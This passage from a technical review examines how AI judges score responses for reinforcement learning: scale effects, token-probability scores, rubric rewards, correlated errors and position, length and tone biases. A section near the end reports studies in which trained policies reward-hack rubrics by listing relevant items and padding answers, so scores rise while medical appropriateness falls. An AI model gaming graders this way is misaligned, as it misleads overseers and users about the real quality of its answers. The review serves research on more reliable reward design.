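The formats selected very different data. On average, two formats' selections shared only 2% of their combined examples at the 10% level and 15% at the 50% level. Yet the resulting models performed about equally well, which suggests that many different selections from this pool are good enough. Even models trained on a random tenth of the prompts came within 2 points of models trained on all of them, so the training was not very sensitive to its data.

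The result also concerns imitation, where a tie only means picking at random among responses that the judge liked equally. In reinforcement learning, a group of tied responses gives the policy no training signal. Coarse scores could therefore do more harm as rewards than they did as a filter.

### Ceilings and favorite values

Judges often give scores near the top of the scale. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had four open-weight models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem came with ten solutions, five of them wrong, and the instructions reserved a 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions. The two GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the scale, while the two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, concentrated their scores near 10. With both Qwen3 judges, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the average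 for their problem. This can happen when most scores are near 10 and a few low ones pull the average down.

The ceiling harmed the final rankings less than these figures suggest. The larger Qwen judge ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. However, each solution's score was the average of 64 gradings, and averaging can separate solutions that tie on a single grading. A developer who grades each solution only once would probably see a larger effect from the ceiling.

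An older study, *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), used Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 to score 246 articles from leading information systems journals on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores varied little, with an average of 8.3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a minimum of 6.0. High scores are reasonable for articles that had passed peer review, but such a small spread makes the articles hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues model this as compressing the full scale into a shorter one. If true quality spans the nine points from 1 to 10 and the judge's scores span only three, a one-point difference in score represents a three-point difference in quality. A judge that gives only whole-number scores then misses many smaller differences.

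Scores often cluster near the top of the scale in ordinary chat data too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found high ratings for both the better and the worse response in a pair, and frequent ties. However, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale and scored toward the middle. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges favor particular scores, such as 4, and that reordering the rubric or relabeling the scores did little to change most judges' preferences. Since the pattern varies by judge and by task, a developer can learn more from a histogram of a few hundred scores on their own data than from any general rule.

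### Scores that depend on the endpoints

An AI judge's scores depend on where the scale starts and ends, as well as on how many values it has. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the range and kept the question, response and criteria fixed. It tested thirteen ranges, from familiar ones such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 to odd ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the responses. Compared with the 0–5 range, the other ranges moved 14% of individual scores by more than 10 points. The share was 20% on open-ended tasks such as writing and 12% on tasks with checkable answers.

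Some endpoints were far worse than others. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave 78% of responses a 7.0, which converts to 100 on a 0–100 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it still gave 7.0 most often, to 59% of responses, although 7.0 converts to only 80 on that scale. The judge seems to have treated the round number as the top mark even when the stated maximum was higher. After conversion, 82% of scores from the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–100 scale.

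Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On the competition problems in MATH-500, 65% of scores had differed from the 0–5 results by more than 10 points, and the instruction cut that share to 3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the share fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because few open-ended answers are plainly perfect.

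Few developers would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and results differed less among familiar scales. On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The 0–5 result is more worrying for training because the judge gave a 5 to 79% of responses across six benchmarks. That alone puts the tie probability above 0.62 and limits the scale to 1.6 effective levels. If those scores were independent, 39% of groups of four responses would receive all 5s, and the real share would be higher because some prompts are easier than others. A policy would learn nothing from such groups, even though many of the answers were correct and deserved full marks.

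Stronger judges' scores tended to change less when the scale changed. Moving from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale shifted 13% of GPT-5.4's scores and 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's by more than 10 points. Eight models kept the same order on two benchmarks under all six scales tested, even where their average scores fell by nearly 10 points. This is reassuring for leaderboards, which average over hundreds of prompts, but uneven shifts in individual scores have less chance to cancel out when a policy learns from a few responses to one prompt.

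Two studies found different scales to be best, but they measured different things. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how closely the values of judges' scores matched human ratings on six benchmarks, and found the closest match on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on a 0–10 scale. Gondara and colleagues measured whether the judge put responses in the right order, and found that a 0–100 scale did best. When training compares responses within a group, the order of the scores and the gaps between them matter more than how closely the scores match human ratings.

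### Expected scores from token probabilities

Many ties occur because greedy decoding keeps only the judge's most likely score and discards the probabilities of the others. The main remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did in direct RLAIF.

The program looks up the probability of each allowed value and divides these by their total, because a little probability always goes to tokens that aren't scores. On a 1–5 scale, the average is then

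expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a judge assigns one response a 0.9 probability of scoring 4 and a 0.1 probability of scoring 5. For a second response, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding outputs 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.1 and 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4, so the second response ranks higher. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the same kind of case to prove that two different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score.

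The method also works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of all tokens that mean yes by the combined probability of yes and no, which turns a one-bit verdict into a continuous score. With expected scores, even an accept-or-reject format would produce few exact ties. The ties in the five-format experiment therefore come from the format and greedy decoding together, as Gondara and colleagues acknowledge.

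Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the average with the most likely answer in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used four judges and two datasets of response pairs, RewardBench and MT-Bench, where human annotation identifies the better response. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task and prompt, including some in which the judge saw both responses at once. The table gives accuracy when the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without written reasoning.

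| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, expected score | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Nearly all of the gain from using the expected score comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the better response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so replacing 0.5 with 0.72 on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 percentage points of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation (35% of pairs, 69% correct) gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The token probabilities evidently contain information about quality that the printed score leaves out.

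Wang and colleagues found that widening the scale from 9 values to 99 did not make either judge more accurate. When they used each judge's most likely score, GPT-4o tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy didn't improve. When they used expected scores, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.3 points and Llama's stayed the same. Together with the five-format results, this suggests there is little reason to offer a judge many more than about ten values, at least when the program can read the probabilities.

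### Limits of expected scores

The method works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a short explanation first, the average standard deviation of its score probabilities on RewardBench fell from 10% to 4% of the scale. By the time it scores, the judge has already argued for one conclusion, and the probabilities reflect that argument rather than others it might have written. For Llama, the explanation cut the accuracy of expected scores from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than a point. These judges date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over to current models that reason at length. The narrower spread is more likely to carry over, since any score that follows a finished argument depends on that argument.

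Some models concentrate their probability on one score even without reasoning first. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that token probabilities are often poorly calibrated and heavily concentrated on the most likely answer, which leaves the probability-weighted average close to the printed score. Averaging also doesn't remove a judge's bias toward particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) routinely computes expected scores and still treats this bias as a separate problem to correct.

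Limited access to token probabilities is a practical obstacle. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Gemini exposed no token probabilities at the time and that ChatGPT showed only the five most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* used a commercial service that showed twenty. Five tokens may be enough for a 1–5 scale but can cut off part of the distribution on a 0–100 scale. Developers who run an open-weight judge themselves don't have this problem.

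An expected score also mixes quality with uncertainty. A judge that gives 1 and 5 equal probability produces the same 3.0 as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. Near the top of the scale, the differences that expected scores reveal can be tiny, and GRPO's rescaling enlarges them. If a judge prints a 10 for four responses but their expected scores are 9.99, 9.99, 9.99 and 9.95, they get the same advantages as if they had scored 10, 10, 10 and 1. Whether that helps depends on whether the 0.04 gap reflects a real difference in quality, and Wang and colleagues did not test expected scores in training.

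### Repeated sampling

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the judge the same question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and average the scores. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) does this with about 100 sampled outputs per input. The approach also suits judges that reason before scoring, because each sample can contain a different argument and the average reflects the scores from all of them.

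A single random sample is noisier than greedy decoding. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating of the same response. Averaging reduces the noise slowly. For the two responses with expected scores of 4.1 and 4.4, eight samples of each estimate the 0.3 gap with a standard error of about 0.2, and a hundred samples of each reduce the error to about 0.06. Token probabilities give the gap exactly from one call per response.

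Son and colleagues found that averages of eight or more gradings differed from the average of all 64 by less than 5% of the scale, or half a point out of ten. A difference near that limit is small for a judge that uses the whole scale but large for one that puts most solutions between 9 and 10. Repeated grading also takes more compute when the judge's reasoning is longer. Their larger Qwen judge generated about 12,000 tokens per grading, so grading each of four responses eight times would take nearly 390,000 tokens for a single training prompt.

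## Scores for separate aspects and parts of a response

Developers can also get more detail from a judge by asking narrower questions. The judge can score several aspects of a response, check it against a rubric, or mark individual sentences, reasoning steps or tokens. Each method produces several judgments that developers have to turn into rewards, and how they do this can matter as much as the judgments.

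### A score for each aspect

To score aspects, a judge reads the prompt, a response and a definition of each aspect, and returns one number per aspect. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback this way, rating every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For reinforcement learning, a program then combines the numbers:

reward = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_K s_K

Here s_k is the score for aspect k and w_k is its weight. Suppose one response scores 9 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, and another scores 6 and 8. With equal weights they tie. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty, the first response ranks higher, 7.4 to 6.8. If the weights are swapped, the second ranks higher, 7.2 to 6.6. The developer has to choose the weights, because the scores don't determine them.

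Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, showed how sensitive a policy can be to these weights. Human workers marked three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, unsupported facts, and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind and added up the weighted rewards. Lowering only the relevance weight, from 0.4 to 0.2, made the average answer 46% longer. The share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of sub-sentences that passed the relevance model fell from 64% to 43%.

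Wu and colleagues regard the adjustable weights as an advantage, since the same labels can train a concise model or a thorough one. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the weights are arbitrary. A labeler who gives an overall preference makes the same trade-off without recording it, and the developer can't change it afterwards.

Scores for different aspects can also favor different responses, which makes preference training less effective. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. They built datasets in which each pair had a label for only one aspect, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them with DPO. As the level of conflict rose from 10% to 30%, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.1% to 16.4%.

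To address this, they kept the pairs on which the other aspects support the label. They trained a small reward model for each aspect, then added up the labeled winner's leads over the loser in the other aspects' scores. If a label for honesty favors response A, and the models for the other three aspects give A leads of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the total is 0.6 and the pair is a good candidate to keep. Training on the 30% of pairs with the highest totals raised the win rate to 26.1%, compared with 19.6% for a random 30%. The win rate was still 24.7% at the highest level of conflict.

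Training a policy only on pairs where the aspects agree works well if the conflicts are mostly labeling errors, as Zhang and colleagues assume. But Wu and colleagues' results show that some conflicts are real trade-offs, and this training gives the policy little guidance on those.

In the same experiment, preferences derived from the average of the aspect ratings gave a win rate of 22.2%, against 20.0% for UltraFeedback's overall preferences. On a second dataset, HelpSteer, the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 9.6% against 10.0%. Averaging aspect ratings therefore brought little reliable benefit over using overall judgments.

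### Rewards for sentences, steps and tokens

A judge's scores can also show where in a response a problem occurs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. An outcome-level reward goes to the last token of the response, a step-level reward to the last token of each reasoning step, and a token-level reward to every token. In all three cases, the goal of training is to maximize the sum of the rewards.

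The placement of rewards matters because a token can affect only what comes after it. Suppose a judge gives three sentences rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. If the policy receives the total of 0.5 at the end of the response, tokens in all three sentences get the same credit. If it receives each reward at the end of its sentence, tokens in the sentence with the negative reward get less credit than the others: tokens in the first sentence get credit for all three rewards (0.5), tokens in the second for the last two (0), and tokens in the third for the last one (0.5).

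Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reward placement alone by training GPT-2 to produce less toxic text. One version received a single reward for the whole text, based on its toxicity score. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the versions differed only in where the reward arrived. Average toxicity was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the benefit could differ on longer ones.

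Their question-answering experiment scored different types of error at different places in the answer. The policy received +1 or −1, multiplied by the weight, for the relevance of each sub-sentence and the factual accuracy of each sentence, plus one reward for completeness at the end. Workers compared its answers with those of a policy trained on ordinary preference labels, and rated them better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. Each kind of label took about six minutes per question to collect.

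A year later, *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used an AI to locate the problems. Claude 2 read the weaker response in each pair and improved it with as few changes as possible. The researchers then trained a reward model to give the edited tokens higher rewards than the tokens they replaced. A LLaMA-7B policy trained on these token-level rewards beat a reference model 51.6% of the time, against 46.5% for ordinary RLHF. A policy trained on the same edited pairs with one reward per response reached 51.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the better pairs. The remaining 0.4 points are well within the margin of error. Token-level rewards more clearly saved time, cutting reinforcement learning from four hours to two.

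More recent work attaches rubric criteria to reasoning steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge decides whether a solution meets each criterion and which step is responsible. When the judge repeated this ten times on ten solutions, its verdicts agreed 98% of the time and its choice of step more than 99% of the time. This consistency keeps random noise out of the reward, but it does not show that the judgments are correct.

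Errors are harder to label when their locations must be more precise. Workers in the question-answering experiment agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained an error, but rarely on exactly where it began and ended. Summing rewards can also favor long answers. If each acceptable sentence receives 0.5, ten harmless sentences receive five times as much as two good ones. The relevance reward helped prevent this. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied text from its source passages. Rewarding the change in quality, as in the toxicity experiment, avoids the problem because the total depends only on the quality of the finished text.

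### Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria

A rubric replaces broad aspects with specific criteria, usually written for a single prompt. In one medical example from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. The criteria include using the correct formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and explaining why doctors correct the imbalance only partially at first. The judge reads the response with one criterion or the whole list and answers yes or no for each. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

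reward = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3, a response that misses only the third criterion earns 2.3 / 3 ≈ 0.77. The judge can also return a probability for each criterion, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Unlike a preference label, these verdicts show the developer which requirements a response failed.

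Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with ordinary scores by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the results below, they trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge returned one score from 1 to 10 in every row, but what it read alongside the prompt and response differed.

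| Additional material for the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Part of the large gain from 23.9% to 35.9% came from the reference answer. The rubric added about 8 points when no reference was available and about 4 when one was. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favor policies trained on them, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids most of these problems. The best rubric method improved on ordinary scoring there by a smaller margin, 7% in relative terms.

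Gunjal and colleagues also tested the weighted sum of separate verdicts, which performed worse overall than letting the judge read the rubric and choose one score. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for giving the judge detailed criteria, but weaker evidence for scoring those criteria separately.

The choice of weights made little difference in this setting. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so including a wider range of criteria seems to have mattered more than their exact weights.

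In a weighted sum, a criterion's stated weight can also differ greatly from its influence on training. If every response in a group meets a 5-point criterion, subtracting the group's average reward removes those points, so a 1-point criterion that only half of the responses meet determines the advantages. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how well each verdict separates the policy's current responses. Its method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO with the standard sum across four datasets.

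### Errors that do not average out

Adding up many verdicts should reduce noise. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time. Each verdict has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

√(10 × 0.09) ≈ 0.95 points

With errors this small, the total is fairly reliable. If one response actually meets eight criteria and another meets six, the judge scores the weaker one higher about 6% of the time and gives them equal scores another 14% of the time.

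Now suppose the judge's general impression determines all ten verdicts. The response meets every criterion, but 10% of the time the judge dislikes it and marks every criterion as unmet. Each verdict is still 90% accurate and the average total is still 9, but the standard deviation is 3 points. The ten verdicts together give no more information than one. Between these extremes, the total for such a response has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × (1 + 9ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria.

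Psychologists call this tendency the halo effect when it occurs in human raters. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove it, because the impression differs from one response to the next.

It is hard to tell how strong the effect is in AI judges. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests that they measured two or three underlying qualities. But a good report tends to be good in several ways, so correlated scores don't prove correlated errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate correlated errors from real differences in quality in essay grading. After adjusting for the essays' overall quality, it found an average remaining correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. It found no credible evidence that AI judges were worse than trained human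 raters in this respect, though its estimates depended heavily on calibration. With an error correlation of 0.26, the standard deviation in the example would be 1.7 points, nearly twice what it would be if the errors were independent.

An accuracy of 90% may also be optimistic. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five AI judges with physicians' majority verdicts on HealthBench criteria and found agreement of 70% to 80%. At 75% accuracy, the standard deviation with independent errors is 1.4 points, and each criterion that one response meets and another doesn't adds only 0.5 points to the expected gap between their totals, down from 0.8 at 90%.

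One common defense is to judge each criterion in a separate call, so that one verdict can't influence the next. *RubricEval* (2026) found that this improved accuracy, at a higher cost. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges and found that separate calls lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, by 3.0 points when the judges had to explain their verdicts. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. Separate calls also don't guarantee independent errors, since the same judge reads the same response in every call.

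According to the analysis in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), adding a criterion reliably reduces error if it is informative and uncorrelated with the others. If the criteria are correlated, the method of combining them has to account for the correlations.

Adding judges has a similar limitation. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language model judges repeated 96% of one classifier-style judge's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found in *Judging the Judges* (2026) that training on a simple average of several judges' scores produced no better a policy than training on the best single judge's scores. Their ensemble did better when they gave more weight to confident judges and excluded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed.

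### Meeting the criteria without improving the response

Training a policy to satisfy a rubric can make its answers worse overall, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they were not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

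This probably happened because 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Overall quality declined even with the better judge, and training with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge roughly doubled the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical prompts, and an AI judge scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency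 care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if all in a group hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads all the criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

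It was clear before training that the summed reward encouraged naming relevant items without analyzing them. Adding one such name to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Policies trained on the summed reward wrote answers four times as long as before, but limiting the length barely improved appropriateness.

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single overall score recovered nearly 40%. Adding up separate verdicts is therefore part of the problem, but most of the loss remained, which is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults. As in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, one score from a judge that had read the criteria did better than the sum of separate verdicts. A rubric may help more by directing the judge's attention than by producing many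 small rewards.

The harm also depends on the task. With summed rewards, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. Grouping also has a drawback, because larger groups produce more ties. When all the criteria formed one group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of responses.

Other defenses change the rubric during training to keep the policy from exploiting the same gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare the policy's response with a control response and write new criteria based on the differences. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's errors, and makes credit depend on supporting content in the response. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random, so the policy gains less by targeting any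 single one. It also uses a stronger judge from a different model family to check whether higher rewards reflect better answers, a precaution that suits any rubric method.

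## Why AI judges choose unreliably between two responses

An AI judge's choice between two responses can depend on which one comes first, is longer or sounds more confident. Random errors average out over many pairs, but systematic errors consistently favor one kind of response, and training the policy on more labels only makes it learn them more precisely.

### Position bias

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early definition of position bias, and most of the judges it tested favored the first response. The simplest test is to run each comparison in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. That count doesn't show which position the judge favors or how strongly. Gondara and colleagues therefore used graded verdicts to separate a judge's preference for a response from its preference for the first or second position in the prompt.

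They coded a verdict as +2 if the response in slot A was much better, −2 if the one in slot B was, and 0 for a tie. A preference for the response, q, changes sign when the response changes places. A preference for slot A, b, does not:

verdict with the response in slot A = q + b

verdict with the response in slot B = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. If the verdicts are +2 and 0, for example, q and b both equal 1, so the judge favors the slot as strongly as it favors the response.

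The three judges from the five-format experiment each compared 500 responses with the fixed anchor response for the same prompt, seeing each pair in both orders. The table also shows how closely q followed the gap in the reference scores, and how often each judge declared a tie when it compared a response with itself.

| Judge | Preference for the response (q) | Lean toward slot A (b) | Correlation of q with reference gap | Ties on identical responses |
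|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

The negative values of q are expected, because the anchors were better than the average response. DeepSeek and Qwen favored the response in the second position by a third of a step. Nemotron favored the one in the first position by almost a full step, and its verdicts reflected position far more than quality.

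When a judge compares a response with itself, only position can explain a verdict other than a tie. This test confirms Nemotron's bias without assuming that the five verdicts are evenly spaced, as q and b require. But it misses the smaller bias of the other two judges, which almost always returned a tie. The judges tested in 2023 also returned ties for identical answers, but most of them still favored the first slot in other comparisons.

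A small bias toward one slot can have large effects if the schedule of comparisons is unbalanced. In the tournament format, the first-listed response was always in slot A and the last-listed response was always in slot B. On prompts with four responses, DeepSeek selected the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron selected the first-listed one 67.5% of the time. Both figures would be 25% if position had no effect.

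The leading judges have largely lost their bias from the order of the responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the responses in 439 pairs and measured how much more often the verdict changed than when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five language model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 37 and 21 points for two older judges. The bias persists in typed decision models, a newer and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight tested had it, with differences of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

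Nemotron's strong bias doesn't contradict these results, because the judges in the five-format experiment included small models and answered without reasoning, whereas the 2026 judges here wrote a short explanation first. It is unclear whether writing an explanation reduces the bias. With older judges, Wang and colleagues found fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when the judge wrote no reasoning. Developers therefore need to measure position bias with the judge and prompt they will use in training.

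### Whether harder prompts explain the bias

Comparing two responses may be harder than scoring one because the prompt is longer and contains both responses. A judge that can't identify the better response might then choose by position. Some evidence supports this. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), position bias grew with the number of answers in the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models changed their verdicts mostly on close calls. Across most of their tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

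However, difficulty cannot explain why judges lean in opposite directions. Given identical prompts, DeepSeek and Qwen favored slot B, while Nemotron favored slot A. Difficulty also does not fully explain the size of the bias. Two of the decision models are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, and both showed position bias on prompts where the original showed little. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average lean toward the first slot was about twice as large in English as in Urdu, although English is probably the easier language for most judges.

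The most plausible account combines the two explanations. A judge is more likely to default to one slot when the comparison is difficult, and something in the model or its output format determines which slot. If so, shorter responses might reduce position bias, but no single correction for a preferred slot would work for every judge.

### Length, tone and citations

Length bias is harder to measure than position bias because longer answers are sometimes better. One solution is to look at pairs that people consider equally good. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses much more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less than people did.

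Another solution is to estimate the effect of length while holding other features constant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on the researchers who judged the answers, but the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer ones. The AI judges also gave more weight than people did to the variety of sources cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four AI judges, which could not open the sources.

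The third method is to edit a response and see whether the verdict changes. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the 2026 language model judges too often chose the worse response when the better one was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Emotional tone had a larger effect. When the better response had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the 2026 language model judges.

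The results of such edits depend on which response the experimenter changes. Adding an invented citation to the worse response raised the median decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better response lowered it to 41%. The models were less likely to choose responses with invented citations, so a developer who added them only to worse responses would see accuracy rise and miss the bias. Rejecting those responses may be reasonable, since some of the citations were implausible. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and if so, some of the changed verdicts were correct.

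A judge can also choose wrongly out of ignorance rather than bias. If it accepts 7 as the square root of 36, it has made an arithmetic mistake and need not be favoring any irrelevant feature. To separate bias from ignorance, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs that a judge got right, added an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, and measured how often the verdict became wrong. They found significant biases both in judges that write out a verdict and in models that give each response a score.

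### Self-preference and labels of authorship

Judges often give higher marks to their own answers, but those answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by using a task without prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

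Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores. The model with the largest gap, Kimi K2.6, also received high scores from nearly every other judge, which suggests its selections were good. Adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the analysts left out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

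Authorship labels had a clearer effect. The same judges rated selections labeled as their own 4.9 on average and those labeled as another model's 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid this bias by not naming the author in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether judges prefer prose in their own style, because the selections contained no prose.

A judge's preference for one author matters less in training than on a leaderboard. If the policy wrote every response to a prompt, a bonus for that policy's work cancels out when the advantages are computed. A preference for a style doesn't cancel out, because some of the policy's responses will match the style better than others.

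### Labels in the judge's examples

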